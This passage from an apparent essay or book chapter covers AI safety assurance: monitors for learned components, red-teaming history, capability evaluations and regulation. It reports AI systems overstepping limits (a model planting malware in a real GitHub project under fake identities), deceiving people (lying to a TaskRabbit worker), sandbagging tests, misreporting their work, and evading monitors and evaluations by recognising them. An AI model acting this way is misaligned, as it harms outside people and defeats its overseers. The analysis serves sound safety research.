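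ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. Developers must turn the car's safety goals into requirements for the learned component, such as a limit on how often it may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres. They must also specify what the data have to contain, investigate why errors occur, test the component, monitor its performance in service, and argue explicitly that all this evidence is enough. If the network misses people in wheelchairs, developers following ISO 21448 would treat this as a hazard, and under ISO/PAS 8800 they would check whether the training data included enough of them.

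### Sharing the burden with a monitor

Developers now combine these kinds of evidence because none is strong enough alone. Suppose the taxiing aircraft may leave the pavement no more than once in 10 million hours. Testing the whole system directly would take 30 million hours without a failure. Now suppose the network steers dangerously at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop the aircraft at most once in 10,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is

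1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

The figure for the network requires about 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error, and the figure for the monitor requires about 30,000 simulated emergencies. Both tests are practical, and the proof about braking distances gives further reason to trust the monitor.

The other evidence makes these figures believable. The 3,000 hours count only if the test conditions match those in service, so the developers restrict the aircraft to dry taxiways in daylight and show that their data cover the taxiways it will use. Proofs can rule out some errors on images that differ from the tested ones only by small changes in brightness or camera noise. An onboard monitor must also detect when the aircraft has left its permitted conditions. A light sensor can easily detect darkness, but an unfamiliar style of road marking is hard to recognise.

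The weakest assumption is that the network and its monitor fail independently, as it was for the 27 versions of one program that Knight and Leveson compared. If heavy rain both confuses the camera and lengthens the braking distance, the network and the monitor will tend to fail together, and multiplying their failure rates will give far too low a figure. Keeping the aircraft off wet taxiways removes that cause, but such restrictions only cover causes that someone has anticipated.

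The calculation also counts only the failures that the monitor is meant to prevent. A monitor that stops the aircraft unnecessarily could leave it on an active runway. On a motorway, a car's monitor may have no action that is always safe, because braking hard in a fast lane can itself cause a crash.

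## How did red-teaming and evaluations become the default?

The engineers of a neural network that taxis an aircraft can say what it is for, list the conditions in which it may run, and add a simple program that stops the aircraft when something goes wrong. The developers of a general-purpose language model can do none of this. People use the same model to repair software, draft contracts and ask about chest pains, and no list of conditions can cover everything a user might type. The closest equivalent to stopping the aircraft is refusing to answer, but deciding whether to refuse requires interpreting the request, so the monitor is usually another trained network rather than a simple program.

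Developers also don't know in advance what a model will be able to do. They train it to predict the next token, and it picks up other abilities in the process. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, the version with 13 billion weights could add two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion got essentially every sum right. Researchers learned this by testing the models on addition problems, and they have to find dangerous abilities the same way.

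Testing takes two main forms. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or do harm, so that its developers find the failures before anyone else does. An evaluation is a more structured test of what a trained model can do or tends to do.

### From war games to GPT-2

In Cold War exercises, American military planners had a red team play the enemy. Computer security took up the idea with "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported on an attack they had made for the US Air Force on Multics, an operating system whose designers had taken unusual care over security. They found ways in through its hardware, its software and the procedures of the people running it. If they had found none, that would not have proved Multics secure, just as Dijkstra had said that testing can't prove a program free of faults.

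OpenAI applied a milder form of this caution to language models in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a version with 124 million weights first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

In the meantime, outside researchers looked for ways GPT-2 could cause harm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories it had written. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outsiders nine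 months to study the risks, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what finding would stop the release.

### Human and automated attackers

Two studies from 2022 turned red-teaming into a quantitative experiment. In the first, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers to attack language models. Each worker chatted with a model and tried to get something harmful out of it. The model offered two replies at every turn, and the worker continued with the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack had been. The workers produced 38,961 attacks in total.

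The team compared models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and four types. The first was a plain language model. The second had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third wrote 16 replies to each prompt and offered only the two that a separate model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but size made little difference for the other three types.

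This was useful evidence about training methods, because every type of model faced the same kind of attacker, but it was weaker evidence about how safe any one model was. The attackers were crowd workers, not weapons experts or professional hackers. The people Ganguli and colleagues had review the transcripts also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, as MYCIN's judges had disagreed about prescriptions.

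Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human attackers with a model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions. A chatbot based on Gopher answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent.

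The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for provoking offensive answers, which raised the rate of such answers above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. Automated red-teaming is cheap and can try far more questions than people can, but a count of successes can be misleading when, as here, thousands of them expose the same weakness, and the classifier detects only the kinds of harm it has learned to recognise.

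### GPT-4 and extreme risks

Both studies looked mainly for harmful text. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also wanted to know whether the model could do dangerous things, so it asked more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to test it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, tested whether GPT-4 could get money, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. In one trial, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not do all of this. But it had not tested the final version, and it could not train the model further to see whether that would make it more capable.

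Two months later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities set out a general scheme in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They called harm extreme if it was on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to check whether a model has the abilities to cause such harm and whether it tends to use them. Their list of dangerous abilities included cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

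They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, either through deliberate misuse or because the model itself pursued the wrong goals. Developers would use the evaluation results to decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how to protect it from theft. GPT-2's outside testers had no such rule linking their findings to a decision.

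### A biology evaluation, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives a detailed example of how such an evaluation now works. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model.

The evaluation starts with a threat, and Anthropic defines two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

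Testing either threat directly would mean making a weapon, so Anthropic chooses tasks that stand in for parts of the work. A computer can score some of these tasks. In others, experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. In one exercise, teams worked on protecting a crop against an engineered disease, a defensive problem that needs similar skills.

The testers then have to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. In 2022 researchers found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised the score of one version of GPT-3 on a standard set from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. For dangerous tasks, the main obstacle is that a released model refuses them. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse, and gave it web search, research tools and time to reason. This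 version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged that this made no significant difference.

For the automated tests relevant to CB-1, Anthropic decided in advance what score it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to obtain a dangerous virus | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
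| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' safety checks | All criteria met for all 10 viruses with at least one method | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |

Human experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it 4. With so few judges and such different opinions, the choice of experts could easily affect the result.

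None of these scores triggers a decision automatically. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and treated it as if it had. It therefore added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, limited who could get exemptions, paid people to report ways around the safeguards, and guarded the model's weights against theft.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a model is safe. Anthropic had applied the same principle in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons.

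### Do high scores help anyone in a laboratory?

A model that beats virologists on written questions might still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

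Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. They got objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

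The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference could be chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 stages. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

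The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models made no difference. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

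Written tests may overstate the danger from novices, so a developer that acts on them will tend to be too cautious. With biological weapons, that is better than being too lax. Laboratory trials measure the threat more directly but can't keep up with model releases. Two of the companies released new models while this trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks apart.

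### The higher threshold

The trial of novices has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams and new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the model's system card. Teams using the model had 16 hours to complete research exercises, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have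 finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite one. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His first complaint is strong. The automated tests for CB-1 had cut-offs, but the verdict on CB-2 rested on an overall judgement of the model's weaknesses, which outsiders can't check without a stated threshold.

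Anthropic restricted the model's help with biology even though it had judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company released the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model.

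### What is binding and what is voluntary

Companies began to write such procedures down in 2023. That July, seven promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would red-team their models before release. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to the results of capability tests. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies pledged to publish similar frameworks.

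Governments meanwhile set up bodies to run their own tests. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States founded one within NIST. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The institutes have tested several leading models before release with the developers' agreement, but neither began with the power to demand access to a model or stop its release. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

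The European Union went further with its AI Act, which imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines.

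The Act does not specify which tests to run. A code of practice from July 2025 provides much of the detail and generally calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, but following it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, instead requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a company's own promises enforceable. But the company still chooses the tests and thresholds, and can change them if it publishes its reasons.

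The newest arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, in keeping with the administration's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

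On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before they have standards to check the companies against.

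| Arrangement | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Binding, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Detailed methods, usually with outside evaluators | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the Act |
| California's act | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
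| Company frameworks | Tests and thresholds that the company chooses | Voluntary, except where a law such as California's enforces them |
| Testing by government institutes | Access to models, often before release | By agreement |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board review | Voluntary |

None of these sets a minimum score for releasing a model. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is ready, without the outside approval that an aircraft manufacturer needs before a new airliner carries passengers.

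### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes decide not to release a model after testing it themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

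IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. Both findings concern what a model tends to do, the second of the two questions Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to ask. These tendencies would matter less in a less capable model, but people increasingly leave models to work alone for hours and rely on the models' own reports of what they did.

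OpenAI made a sacrifice by giving up a planned launch in its main products, so the case is better evidence than any published framework that testing can change decisions. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether the models OpenAI had already released would have passed.

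## What do evaluations of language models miss?

An evaluation that uses stand-in tasks is valid if doing well on them correlates with being able to do the real task. Often nobody knows whether it does, and the laboratory trial with novices is one reason to doubt it.

Tests of hacking have a similar weakness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data, and cyber ranges, simulated networks that take many steps to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities (2026)* acknowledges that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that takes one over may still fail against a well-guarded company. It also concludes that undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from each other.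 Evaluators can improve these tests by adding defenders and measuring how much the scores fall.

### Abilities that testers fail to find

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, just as Dijkstra said they can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded prompt. On the institute's ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget the testers tried, so somebody with more money could get better results from it.

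No model had previously solved Cooling Tower, one of the ranges. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that about a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model had changed, so better elicitation can't fully explain the improvement. But a model with that success rate would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a short test could easily have missed the ability.

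More effort reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model's weights stay fixed after release, but people keep building better software around them, and a test can't include tools that don't exist yet. Developers can leave a safety margin and test again later, but if they have published the weights, they can't withdraw the model when a later test goes badly.

Elicitation also assumes that the model is trying to do well. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. LLMBase describes a case from OpenAI's 2025 research in which a model reasoned that it should fail some questions on purpose to keep its score below 50 per cent and "survive as the model". It then got only 4 out of 10 right. The scenario was artificial, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. This matters because developers increasingly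 use models to build and grade evaluations.

Repeating a test helps little if the same cause makes the model fail each time. Training the model on correct answers may work better. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations often brought it out without the password. But the demonstrations have to come from someone who can already do the task, and such people become harder to find as models overtake experts.

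### Recognising a test

Testing ordinary software usually relies on the unstated assumption that the program does not detect that it is being tested. Dijkstra's multiplier gives the same product whether an engineer or a customer supplies the numbers. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known exception. Their software used clues such as steering wheel position to recognise a laboratory emissions test, and turned the pollution controls up until the test ended. Engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a language model can pick up something similar in training, because it learns from its data what tests look like and can change its behaviour in response to almost anything in a prompt.

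If a model recognises that it is being tested, its score may not reflect how it behaves in use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to be an evaluation. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the evaluation the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

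Another 2025 project, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles, such as taking no covert actions, before they acted. Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, the models often recognised that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

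### The attack on a real developer

The most thoroughly studied failure of this kind happened during one of the institute's tests. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full ability. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour.

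UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The task was to break into a small test network, but the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Mythos 5 first tried permitted approaches, which failed. It then found that a test machine was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that it could plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do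 with the test.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then created another false identity to vouch for the code. A maintainer rejected it, but the model kept pressing for approval until it used up its token budget. The institute found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

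The faulty instructions explain part of this, since they left the model with almost no legitimate way to succeed. But in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The runs also affected one another, whereas calculations of a failure rate usually treat runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

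Anthropic's own tests had given little warning. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and the risk from misalignment as "very low". By September, it had raised its risk assessment to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Replaying the transcript

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October 2026. The institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026), accompanies a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During the incident, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether that mistake had caused the attack.

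On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 times per model. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the rules.

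After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An evaluation that asked Mythos 5 what it thought of such an attack would therefore have rated it well. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in conditions where they said that this would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did remained clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

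Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 12 per cent it cited the date being 2026, although that was the actual year. Every bad argument favoured "simulated", and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company. The researchers call this evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. That seems likely, but the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and most arguments for that conclusion would have been sound.

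Anthropic replayed the same run from different points. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. This fits the institute's result, since the institute's replays began after Mythos 5 had planned the attack. An evaluation that always starts from a fresh prompt would miss this effect.

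### Why did newer models behave better?

To find out whether the attack was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The institute checked whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
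|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

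Anthropic's release tests had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable, but here Mythos 5 scored 60 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 8 per cent. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of its 200 runs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly said that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly said that it couldn't. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might therefore have scored worse.

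Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, both here and in the company's own replays, where they began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

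The institute searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but the model gave that answer 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Anthropic models mentioned it in their reasoning much more often. In the replays, Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness that it might be facing an alignment test, which generally led it not to attack.

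A model's belief that everything around it is fake could bias the result in the opposite direction, because the model may attack if it expects to do no harm. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and the others in fewer than 10 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet. It still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault. Models also sometimes mistake real situations for fake ones. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 made the mistake while emailing real people.

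These results can't settle the disagreement about the newer models. If we treat Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. But if it recognised nine in ten of those runs as tests and always behaved well in them, only about 30 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the bound for that behaviour would be 10 per cent. Running 3,000 more simulations of the same kind would lower both bounds, but if the model recognised every simulation as a test, no number of runs would show how it behaves otherwise.

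### Better tests, outside testers and monitoring

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models, though two often refused the work. UK AISI reports that it has since added a test that starts with sabotage already under way and checks whether the model continues it. This test should be better at catching the kind of momentum Anthropic described.

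Realism has limits, however. Anthropic says of its own simulated audits that a model's failure to mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of it. Models may also be getting better at spotting simulations faster than the simulations improve, since statements about fabricated results rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The most realistic setting is the real internet, where a test can hurt people. After the incident, the institute committed to running these tests offline until it has stronger controls. This is the right decision, but the lack of internet access gives the models another clue that they are being tested.

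Outside testers address a different weakness, the developer's commercial interest in passing its own tests. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the unflattering results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate four other incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Outsiders can look for things the developer never thought of, but a model can recognise their tests too, as GPT-6 Astra evidently did.

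Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of artificial tests, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that evaluations before deployment had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

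Monitors find a failure only after it has begun, and sometimes much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

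A model's bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the model, would have flagged the attack on the GitHub project immediately. These statements are compatible because they concern different monitors and different incidents, but only the first concerns a monitor that has to judge the model's justifications for its actions.

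### Looking inside the model

All these methods rely on what a model writes or does. Researchers can also examine the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched these numbers in Mythos Preview for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and studied what happened when the company suppressed those signs.

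To check whether a good score depends on the model recognising the test, researchers find a pattern of activity that is strong when the model reads an obvious test and weak when it reads ordinary requests. They suppress the pattern and run the evaluation again. If bad behaviour becomes more common, and suppressing unrelated patterns has no such effect, the original score probably did depend on recognition. If nothing changes, they have learned less, because they may have found the wrong pattern or only part of the right one.

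This kind of evidence could help with the problem that more testing can't solve, but it doesn't come close to fully explaining what a network does. Gross and colleagues couldn't account for everything in the weights of a network that only picks the largest of four numbers. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

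## Can a safety case join tests and proofs?

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine proofs, test results and expert opinion. Its writers have to explain how each supports the conclusion. That makes weak points easier to find but doesn't strengthen them. For learned systems, the steps that connect a proof or a test to the real world usually depend on judgement.

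Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The best-known reform came after explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The government accepted his main one, that each operator should keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which a regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990). The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

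*The lifecycle approach to hazard management* explains that Cullen wanted to replace prescriptive rules with goals. A rule might set the thickness of a fire wall, while a goal might be that the crew can survive a fire, and the operator would have to show how. This approach suits AI because nobody knows which fixed rules would make a language model safe.

### A case for the taxiing aircraft

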